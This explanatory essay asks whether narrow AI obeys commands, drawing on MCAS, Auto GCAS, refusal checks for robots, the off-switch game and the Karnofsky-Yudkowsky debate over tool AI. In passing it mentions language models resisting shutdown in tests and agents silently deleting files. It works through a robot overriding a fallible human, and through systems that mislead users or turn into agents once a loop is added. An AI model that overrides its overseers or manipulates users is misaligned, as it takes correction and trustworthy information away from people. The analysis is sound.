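# Do narrow AI systems obey human commands, and how is autonomy in real products judged?

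## The claim that task-specific AI always obeys

Task-specific AI, usually called narrow AI in the technical literature, is software that does one job or a small family of related jobs. A route planner finds a way between two addresses, a chess engine picks moves, and a credit-scoring model estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. People often say that such systems cannot disobey anyone. If a route planner recommends a left turn and the driver goes right, it calculates a new route from the car's new position, and nobody would call that a conflict of wills. By contrast, many stories about robots are about obedience, which Isaac Asimov wrote into his robots' Second Law.

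The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* applies an older form of the claim to all computers. It says a computer does "whatever we know how to order it to do", because every program consists of elementary operations on 1s and 0s. Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, restricts the claim to narrow AI, which he calls "unalterably obedient" because such systems can perform only the tasks their designers gave them. His example is Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, which learned from more than a million hours of Earth-system data but has no goal beyond minimising forecast error and cannot weigh one value against another. Boland contrasts it with large language models, the general text-producing systems behind chatbots, some of which have resisted shutdown in safety tests.

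Neither version mentions the person who reads the output, and in everyday use that person carries most of the weight. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The system only produces outputs, such as a route, a move or a number.
2. An output changes nothing until a person acts on it.
3. That person is free to reject it.
4. So the system follows commands and never overrides them.

A command here is an instruction from someone entitled to give it. Step 1 depends on whether a system that only gives answers is a mere tool or might count as an agent, which AI researchers have long debated. Step 2 depends on when a recommendation amounts to a decision. Feeds of recommended videos are a hard case because nobody approves each item before it appears. Step 3 is an empirical question about how often people notice that a machine's advice is wrong and whether they then act on what they noticed.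 The conclusion requires a definition of following and overriding. It also requires that the system cannot act alone, which raises the question of how much autonomy real products have and how to measure it.

### What counts as narrow

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". Its examples are ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. The definition doesn't specify a technique, so a narrow system may have learned its behaviour from data or may follow rules that a programmer wrote.

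The saying that a computer does what we order it to do fits less well when the system learned from data. Nobody orders a model that predicts reoffending to rate a particular suspect as high risk. Relins and Birks (2026) explain in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that such a model estimates a probability from regularities in past cases, and that it may reproduce old patterns of inequality without explicit instruction to do so.

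Narrowness also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a well-known scheme with only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticized that scheme and replaced the two categories with a series of levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The lowest level for a working system is mastery of a single task, such as one game, with no transfer to closely related tasks. The next is mastery of a related set of tasks, such as board games in general. Both levels fit the ordinary sense of "narrow".

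Defining narrow AI by its range of tasks is better for testing the claim than defining it by how much human work it takes to fit a system to a new setting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the second definition, under which a system needing a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one needing ten. Most large language models count as narrow on that measure, because people must keep prompting or retraining them as circumstances change. The measure may well be useful, but with it "narrow AI always obeys" would cover systems that the people who say it never had in mind.

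Relins and Birks, who write about policing, give the best reason to take the claim seriously. When developers fix a system's task in advance, they can calculate its error rates, and its output is limited to something like a risk score or the probability that two faces match. This makes it fairly easy to specify where the machine's judgement ends and a human's responsibility begins. The boundary is less clear when a general-purpose model writes a free-text analysis of a case, because the model does the analytical work itself. But a clear boundary doesn't ensure that the officer exercises any judgement, and Relins and Birks accept that the record of narrow AI in criminal justice rules out any guarantee of safety.

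### The person between the output and the world

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument describe what engineers and regulators call decision support, in which software gives a person a score, forecast, ranking or recommendation and leaves the final act to them. The concept is defined unusually carefully in medicine. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, such software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision, but its makers must not intend it to "replace or direct" the clinician's judgement. To stay outside the rules for medical devices, the software must also, among other conditions, let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation.

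The FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA oversight, while a similar program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Both programs only produce a prediction, but they differ in whether the clinician has a fair chance of rejecting it on good grounds. Step 3 assumes the clinician has that chance.

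Once software does things as well as advising, two further terms come in. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. What separates them is the effect of doing nothing. If the person in the loop is asleep, no action takes place; if the person on the loop is asleep, it goes ahead. (Engineers divide this territory more finely, into levels of automation.)

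"Human in the loop" also has looser uses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. The idea of a person who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, and the idea of a person who authorises consequential actions comes from debates over autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the phrase covers people whose feedback helps to train a model. Somebody who labels training data is "in the loop" in this last sense but has no veto over what the finished system does, so the phrase alone does not establish step 3.

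A machine can also be autonomous even if a human has the power to intervene. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human's role in selecting and engaging targets, and less by technical sophistication. Its 2023 directive, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported, counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further human input. This expressly included weapons designed to let a supervisor override them. The wording may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the think tank CSIS.

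The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, is more sceptical still about the person overseeing the system. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists two ideas behind the argument as flawed assumptions, namely that no automated decision takes place as long as a human supervises the system, and that the human always has real authority to decide otherwise. Staff may fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later turns out to be right, or may feel unqualified to challenge it. In a checklist, EDPS (2026) added that how well oversight works depends a good deal on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. Whether step 3 is true therefore depends on the workplace, and the answer could differ between two hospitals.

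### Whose commands?

The argument treats commands as if they all came from one person. A system in use normally has four parties around it: the designer who builds it, the operator who deploys it, the user who works with it and the affected person whom its output touches. (Aviation and military writers often say "operator" for the person at the controls, who in this scheme is the user.)

In credit scoring, for example, a company designs a formula that predicts missed payments, and a bank sets its lending software to refuse anyone who scores below 600. A loan officer who uses the score wants to approve a customer whose score is low because of a hospital bill he has since paid. The customer has asked the bank to disregard the old debt, but he has no authority to order it to. If the software blocks the loan, it follows the bank's command and stops the loan officer from approving the customer.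 Whether it has disobeyed her depends on whether she was entitled to order the approval, and the bank may have decided that she was not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a system's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms. This definition allows for the same differences in interests, because the humans may be developers, users, a specific community or society as a whole. The "we" in "whatever we know how to order it to do" also covers people who may want opposite things. Even if the first three steps of the argument are true, they establish only that the system cannot overrule the person who reads its output. An operator could still use the system to overrule that person.

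### Range of tasks and power to act

The everyday claim also confuses how many kinds of task a system can do ("narrow") with how much it can change in the world without anyone's help ("it only recommends"). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat these as separate properties, which they call generality and efficacy. In their example of a financial adviser, one version can only recommend trades, while another executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The range of tasks could be much the same in both.

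They also rated four real systems on each property, from 0 to 5:

| System | Range of tasks | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot with tools such as browser control | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 2 | 4 |

Waymo's car has a smaller range of tasks than either chatbot but more power to act. The levels are judgement calls, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as heuristics, and both chatbots are long out of date. But the point about the car hardly depends on the exact levels, because a machine that only drives can still hit someone.

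Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's method for scoring power bears directly on step 2. They combine how much a system can change in its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or "mediated". In mediated surroundings, a system can affect the physical world only through a person's interpretation, decision or action, which is the situation step 2 describes. They reserve a score of zero for systems that can only observe. A system with limited influence through people gets a 2, and one with comprehensive influence through people gets a 4, the same as the driverless car. Even if an output changes nothing until a person acts on it, it may still shape a great deal of what people do.

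A system's power to act also depends on how someone has connected it. The bank could show the credit score above to a loan officer as one consideration among several, or it could use the same formula to refuse applications automatically. Anyone checking the claim that the system "only recommends" therefore has to look at how the bank uses it as well as at the software. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) excludes narrow AI from its scope but calls it potentially "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

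Five systems span most of the range between pure advice and independent action. The everyday claim that task-specific AI always obeys is easiest to defend for a route planner, at least while a driver can see the road and turn the other way. In a driverless car, route planning is one of the machine's own subtasks, and there is no such driver. A credit score also resembles pure advice, but it concerns a third person and reaches that person through an institution with its own rules.

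The aircraft flight-control function is the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the stabiliser of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its job was very narrow, and it acted directly rather than making recommendations. According to the EDPS, it sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with inadequate training and little information about the system hesitated or struggled to override it. These failures contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. This is a problem for Boland's reasoning. Limiting a system to its designed task doesn't prove that it will obey the people on board, since it may do that task against their wishes.

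The driverless car also combines a modest range of tasks with direct control over the physical world, in its case on public roads. The coding agent, a program that writes and changes software over many steps, differs because it typically runs on a general-purpose language model. It is narrow mainly in what its makers sell it for, and Relins and Birks warn that tailored packaging can make a general model look like a purpose-built tool. Coding agents often ask the user for approval as they work, which puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless list silently editing or deleting files among the things an agent may do, and they point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

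## Following, refusing and overriding a command

A machine can respond to a command in several ways, and people ordinarily describe most of them as "not listening". The everyday argument mentions only two when it concludes that a narrow system follows commands and never overrides them. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the differences. Suppose its owner tells it to clean the kitchen and, some minutes later, presses its stop button.

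| Term | Meaning | What the vacuum cleaner does |
|---|---|---|
| Executing | Carrying out the operations in its program, whether or not anyone has given a command | Turns its wheels and spins its brush |
| Complying | Doing what a command calls for, because the command came | Cleans the kitchen |
| Misreading | Acting on a command but getting its content wrong | Cleans the hall, because its map has the rooms mislabelled |
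| Refusing | Registering a command, not carrying it out, and signalling as much | Stays on its dock and lights up "bin full" |
| Ignoring | Carrying on as if no command had come, with no signal | Keeps cleaning the bedroom |
| Pre-empting | Acting before anyone has given a command on the matter | Sets off because a sensor detects crumbs |
| Overriding | Acting against a command in force, or stopping it from taking effect | Starts up again five seconds after the owner pressed stop |

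A working program is always executing, even while it does any of the other things in the table. A vacuum cleaner that restarts after its owner has stopped it may be executing its program flawlessly. The old saying that a computer does whatever we know how to order it to do is true of executing, but people find it reassuring because they think it is about complying.

Refusing and overriding are easy to confuse because in both cases the person doesn't get what they asked for. A machine that refuses withholds its help but leaves the owner free to do the job another way, such as with a broom, while a machine that overrides defeats something the person has done or is trying to do by other means. The difference shrinks when the machine is the only means available. The loan officer in the earlier example can lend only through the bank's software, so its refusal stops her as effectively as an override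 would. Refusing an order to stop is also an override, because the machine continues what the person is trying to end.

Anyone using these terms also needs to say who is being followed, refused or overridden, because the lending software may comply with the bank and override the loan officer in a single act. None of the definitions includes a motive, so a system can override someone without wanting anything.

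### Does a thermostat obey?

When someone types 7 × 8 into a calculator and it shows 56, most people would say that it worked, and few would say that it obeyed. Robert Paul Wolff offered one philosophical explanation in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), where he argued that obeying someone means doing what he says because he says so. Someone who was about to leave the room anyway isn't obeying if he leaves when told to. On this view, obedience seems to require understanding that a command is a command and being able to weigh it against other reasons and decline, neither of which a calculator can do.

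If obeying a command requires being able to do otherwise, the claim that narrow AI always obeys is doubtful even without evidence from real products. Narrow systems would neither obey nor disobey. Boland's phrase "unalterably obedient" would nearly contradict itself, since a system that cannot do anything else, such as a calculator, would not be obeying.

However, obedience may not require the ability to do otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined a person who decides to do something without knowing that someone else stands ready to force the same decision on him if he wavers. Frankfurt thought this person could be responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Similarly, a recruit who salutes willingly on command has surely obeyed, even if a hidden device would have raised his arm if he had not. The requirement to understand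 the command is harder to doubt, although armies drill soldiers to respond before they think and call this obedience.

The functional view does not require the inner conditions. A system obeys a kind of command if it reliably does what the command calls for, and would have done something else had the command been different. A thermostat passes this test because it heats the room to 20 degrees when set to 20 and stops at 18 when set to 18. A stone dropped by someone saying "fall" does not pass, because it would also have fallen if the person had said "rise". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) and credited thermostats with simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. One can accept that a thermostat obeys in the functional sense without accepting that it has beliefs.

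On the functional view, even a light switch obeys, which is an obvious objection to it. But the everyday claim only makes sense with a standard this low, because the people who make it are talking about route planners and chess engines, which don't grasp commands in Wolff's sense. Those people want to know whether a person's commands take effect, and the functional view addresses that directly.

It also allows a thermostat to disobey. If its sensor fails and it heats the room to 26 degrees, most people would just call that a fault. Now suppose an electricity company can adjust the thermostat remotely on hot afternoons. The owner sets the cooling to 22 degrees, the company raises the setting to 25, and the room gets warmer. The thermostat is working, but it has complied with the company and overridden the owner, unless the owner gave up the right to command 22 degrees in return for a lower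 bill.

### MCAS and the pilots of the 737 MAX

The stakes were much higher in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of the previous model, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, described the original rule to the US Senate as chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. It was short:

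1. If the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully retracted and either angle-of-attack sensor reads above a threshold, move the stabiliser to bring the nose down.
2. When the reading drops below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.
3. If the pilots use the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser, stop. If the reading is still high five seconds later, start again.

The aircraft had two sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS, even if the other disagreed. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right for the whole flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew used their switches to bring the nose back up, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost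 two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

When pilots press the trim switches to raise the nose, they are giving a command that they are entitled to give. MCAS overrode that command by letting it take effect and then undoing it. The pilots overrode MCAS in return, and only they could tire as this was repeated. MCAS did not ignore the command, because it stopped moving the stabiliser when the pilots pressed the switches. It did not refuse the command either, because the pilots got no indication that a system was declining to carry it out.

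The pilots could also stop MCAS more permanently with two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor fault but a different crew, the captain used them. He then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor off again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. But the switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, so pilots who use them to stop MCAS have to correct what it has already done by hand, which is slower.

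That drawback mattered on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019. The left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that the pilots used them after the second nose-down movement. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, which suggests that the motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

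Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also rejected an indicator light for the system, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In principle, the pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because Boeing expected them to recognise a stabiliser moving on its own and follow the existing emergency procedure, which includes using the cutout switches.

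Boeing tested this expectation in a simulator, but Sumwalt reported that the test only moved the stabiliser. It did not simulate a failed sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Partly because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, it classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. The crews on the two fatal flights and the earlier Lion Air flight responded in different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed.

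The sensor malfunctioned, but MCAS responded to the high reading exactly as its designers had specified, including by starting again after five seconds. It is therefore accurate to say that MCAS overrode its users, even though it had no learning, general intelligence or goals of its own.

However, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Boeing had in effect given two kinds of instruction, a control rule for the software and requirements for how the finished system should behave. MCAS followed the rule but did not meet the requirements, so even the more modest claim that a narrow system obeys its designer depends on which of the designer's instructions is meant.

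### Auto GCAS and a pilot's last 1.5 seconds

Taking control away from a pilot can also save the pilot's life. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), whose job is as narrow as that of MCAS, keeps a fighter jet from flying into the ground. In *Point of Recovery*, written for the US Air Force, Shapiro explains that the software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

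Shapiro described a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, in another jet, could only shout over the radio. The student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when his F-16 righted itself and climbed.

An unconscious pilot gives no commands, so in that case the software pre-empted him. But a pilot who is awake can be so absorbed in a target that he keeps diving. He is still giving a command through the stick, and for a few seconds Auto GCAS acts against it. Auto GCAS therefore overrides pilots, as MCAS did, but for a purpose that nearly all of them share, and its designers took care in deciding when it may do so.

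Engineers ranked the requirements for Auto GCAS, the software that steers a jet away from the ground, and put preventing collisions last. The first two are "do no harm", which rules out endangering the jet or its pilot, and "do not interfere", which leaves the pilot free to fly low, fight and fly in close formation. To decide when the software should act, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and rate how anxious they felt about the time remaining. They set it to act 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still avoid the ground. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown the system, and pilots told them that it did not step in sooner than they would have done themselves. These pilots had worked on the development of Auto GCAS and liked its engineers,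 so others might have judged it more harshly. Shapiro, however, counted 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 evaluation flights without a failure.

The pilot can also override Auto GCAS, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. A 737 MAX pilot could stop MCAS too, so the two systems differ more in what the pilot has to know and do than in whether an override exists. Pilots know that Auto GCAS is there, and it acts once and returns control when the danger is over. MCAS kept reactivating because of one faulty sensor, while many other alarms were going off in the cockpit.

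Lockheed Martin says Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Tal Galor, the head of the company's Israeli branch, gave the same figures as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary by the Air Force laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s.

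Whether an incident counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* looked at three incidents in another jet, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with all three saves, while Lockheed Martin credited it with only one. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the disoriented pilot pulled up on his own, so in this report's terms the alert was advice that the pilot took.

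A count of saves also leaves out the harm a system can do by stepping in when nothing is wrong. The US Navy devoted a good deal of its testing to this risk when it prepared a similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets. The system was due to reach the fleet in 2026 and acts only after the pilot has missed every visual and audible warning. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reported that one squadron flew 16 flights over desert and mountains just to check for false warnings and needless recoveries. "Any time a system is designed to intentionally take control," the squadron's commander said, "extreme diligence is required."

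Civil aviation has the same problem, and its pilots are less well trained. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, proposed a way to approve the technology for small private aircraft, provided regulators limit nuisance activations as well as dangerous ones. Their evidence on nuisance activations is encouraging, but 53 flights totalling about 61 hours is a small sample for a device that would be installed in thousands of aircraft.

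A system can also pre-empt the human and then continue with their consent. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) described the first real emergency in which Garmin's automatic system landed an aircraft. The system engaged on its own when the cabin air became too thin. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to let it finish the flight because of cloud, mountains and ice. It landed them near Denver.

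### When a machine should refuse

Pilots' organisations tend to favour always letting the human overrule the automation. In *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA holds that pilots must be able to override or disengage these systems instantly and must keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft allow an exception. They require that the crew can override automation, including an automatic decision to abort a mission, when switching to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". Designers may therefore withhold manual control during the seconds when handing it over would destroy the spacecraft.

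Both rules are about people who take over from a machine. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015) looked at the reverse case in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, and worked out when a robot should turn down a spoken order. Their robot accepts a directive only if it passes five checks:

- **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
- **Capacity:** is it physically able to do it?
- **Priority and timing:** can it do it now, given its other tasks?
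- **Role and obligation:** does the speaker's relationship to the robot oblige it to comply?
- **Permissibility:** would the act break a norm, such as a rule about safety?

When a check fails, the robot can give that failure as its reason, so it is refusing the command rather than ignoring it. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the method with a small humanoid robot on a table. The robot declined an order to walk forward over the edge because doing so was unsafe, but walked when the person promised to catch it. In another exchange, it declined to walk into an obstacle, then declined an order to turn off its obstacle detection because the person had no authority to give that order.

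A robot that doesn't carry out an order because it lacks the knowledge, ability or time isn't disobeying, just as a jammed printer isn't. The checks on role and permissibility are more interesting because they can lead a robot to refuse an order it could carry out. The role check also fits the earlier definition of a command. If a stranger tells a delivery robot to hand over a parcel, the robot can refuse without disobeying anyone, because the stranger isn't entitled to command it. Real products have to determine who is entitled to give commands, for example when a police officer waves a driverless car through a red light.

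The robot dropped its refusal when the person promised to catch it, which shows that the method can respond to new information. But the robot took the person's word, so a liar could have made it walk off the table. The checks also work only if someone has written down the relevant norms beforehand and the robot can tell whether an act would break one. Asimov's Second Law, the best-known fictional rule of this kind, similarly makes exceptions to obedience that depend on the robot's judgement of harm.

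### The off-switch game

A machine often cannot tell whether an act would be good or bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models this with a robot that is considering an act whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and let them decide whether to switch it off.

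Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot defers, the person allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or zero. That average cannot be below zero or below the average of U, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if, by the robot's estimate, the act could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain the act is good calculates no gain from deferring, even if it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argued for building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

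For example, suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch off | nothing happens | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

The fallible judge stops a fifth of the good acts and lets through a fifth of the bad ones. For an error rate e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. Switching off is worth 0, so deferring is better as long as e is below 3/7, about 43%. Even a rather bad judge is therefore worth consulting, but deferring to one who tosses a coin is worth −1, which is worse than switching off.

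The calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Someone who approves everything judges every good act correctly and every bad act wrongly. Deferring to that person is worth −2, the same as not asking, whatever formal authority they hold.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* what a robot should do when it knows that the person giving orders makes mistakes. In their model, a person gives a series of orders and the robot uses them to estimate what the person really prefers. They showed that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on a good estimate can serve that person better than one that carries out each order literally.

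In the example above, that can happen if the probability of +10 rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Acting at once is then worth 7, while deferring to the judge who errs 20% of the time is worth 6.8. Even after this judge has said no, there is a 69% chance that the act is good, and going ahead is worth slightly more on average than stopping. A robot that computes all this correctly would override the judge for the judge's own benefit.

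The robot's estimate may be wrong, however. Milli and colleagues also found that a robot whose model of what a person cares about leaves out something important can do worse than one that simply obeys. In the same example, if the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9 and is right, overriding the judge gains 0.2. If the true figure is 0.6, overriding turns an expected 3.2 into −2, a loss of 5.2. If those were the only two possibilities, the robot would have to be more than 96% sure of its estimate for overriding to be the better choice. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots might sensibly decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience. In this example, obeying when overriding would have been better loses only 0.2.

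Most narrow systems do none of this arithmetic while they run. MCAS had no estimate of how likely its sensor was to be wrong, and no way to give more weight to a pilot who had just contradicted it 20 times. The designer decides in advance whose input counts when the human and the machine conflict, and the machine applies that decision in situations the designer may never have considered. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would reliably notice a wrong movement and correct it promptly, but they never tested that assumption with the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Auto GCAS's engineers in effect judged that a pilot who has not pulled up with 1.5 seconds left probably won't. On the F-22, the pilot makes part of the decision by setting the minimum altitude that the software uses.

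## Whether a system that only gives answers is a tool or an agent

MCAS and Auto GCAS move an aircraft's controls, while a route planner only gives answers. AI researchers have argued since at least 2011 about whether much more capable systems could work the way a route planner does. In this debate, a "tool" works out what to do and leaves a person to do it, while an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

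### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute. The Institute feared that an AI far more intelligent than humans would reshape the world to suit a badly specified goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky objected that the Institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program rewards tricking anybody.

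Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent executes it. He thought that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by speaking its answers, could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He expected this separation to be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI) too, by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.

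Karnofsky distinguished what he called a tool, which has no goals, from an "oracle AI", the name researchers already used for a system that only answers questions. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent with its own goals, and people tried to control it by limiting its contact with the world. In another version, its designers gave it the goal of answering helpfully, which might be as hard to specify as any other goal. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately.

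In an email exchange, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute, asked Karnofsky what such a powerful tool might do, and Karnofsky agreed that it would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). So even if his argument is right, it shows only that the tool is safe for the person asking the questions. Everyone else depends on what that person asks for, much as the bank's customer depends on how the bank uses the credit score.

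### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where the two men debated, summarises his view that tools raise similar problems of specification and safety. He reached this view in three steps.

Yudkowsky began with the search, which already needs a standard for what counts as good. A route planner can't examine every possible route across a country, so it uses shortcuts that discard most of them, and the routes it displays depend on those shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule. Harder questions demand more of the search. Researchers needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new methods and write new programs to do it. Yudkowsky argued that a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would have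 to do original research before it displayed anything.

Some years before, he had made the stronger claim that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky quoted this in the part of his critique reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He found the claim vague. Ordinary software searches hard for good answers and then just displays them, and Karnofsky wanted to know why more powerful software could not do the same.

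People also cannot check a plan they do not understand. If the chess computer Deep Blue tells a player to move a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a far more capable system recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may have no way to confirm that the protein will even fold as predicted. They can still reject the recommendation, but they have no good grounds for deciding either way.

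Requiring answers that the user can understand is an obvious fix, but Yudkowsky concluded that this makes the user's mind part of what the system has to score, so a wrong standard does damage whatever the interface. If the system ranks answers by how good the outcome is, a falsehood that leads the user to a good outcome can outrank the truth. If it ranks them by accuracy, it may favour predictions that come true because people believe them. One forum member imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and takes his own life, which ends the disease at no cost.

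Whether a system that only gives answers is an agent depends largely on what "goal" means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Suppose a route planner predicts 30 minutes for route A and 34 for route B, and displays A. It has ranked the two routes without comparing what would happen if the driver saw A with what would happen if the driver saw B. Suppose instead that its makers score it on how often drivers accept its suggestions. Labelling route A "28 minutes" might then score better than showing the predicted 30, and a system that learned this would mislead drivers without malice.

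Yudkowsky's first step is therefore true of every route planner but fairly harmless by itself, because a standard for ranking routes isn't a preference about what drivers do. His argument becomes serious when the score includes the user's reaction. Scoring the reaction may be hard to avoid for very complicated plans, since somebody has to decide what a good explanation is, and Karnofsky's phrase "user-friendly manner" doesn't define one.

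### Adding a loop

Tallinn raised a more practical problem. However safe an adviser is, a very short program can turn it into an agent:

```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    score the options, using the latest data
    take the option with the highest score
    carry it out      (an adviser displays it and stops)
    collect new data on what happened
```

The difficult part of building an agent is scoring the options, and a system that only gives advice already does that. In Tallinn's example, somebody writes a "master" program that repeatedly queries an oracle for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends whatever it recommends. Asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely". He doubted that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded person.

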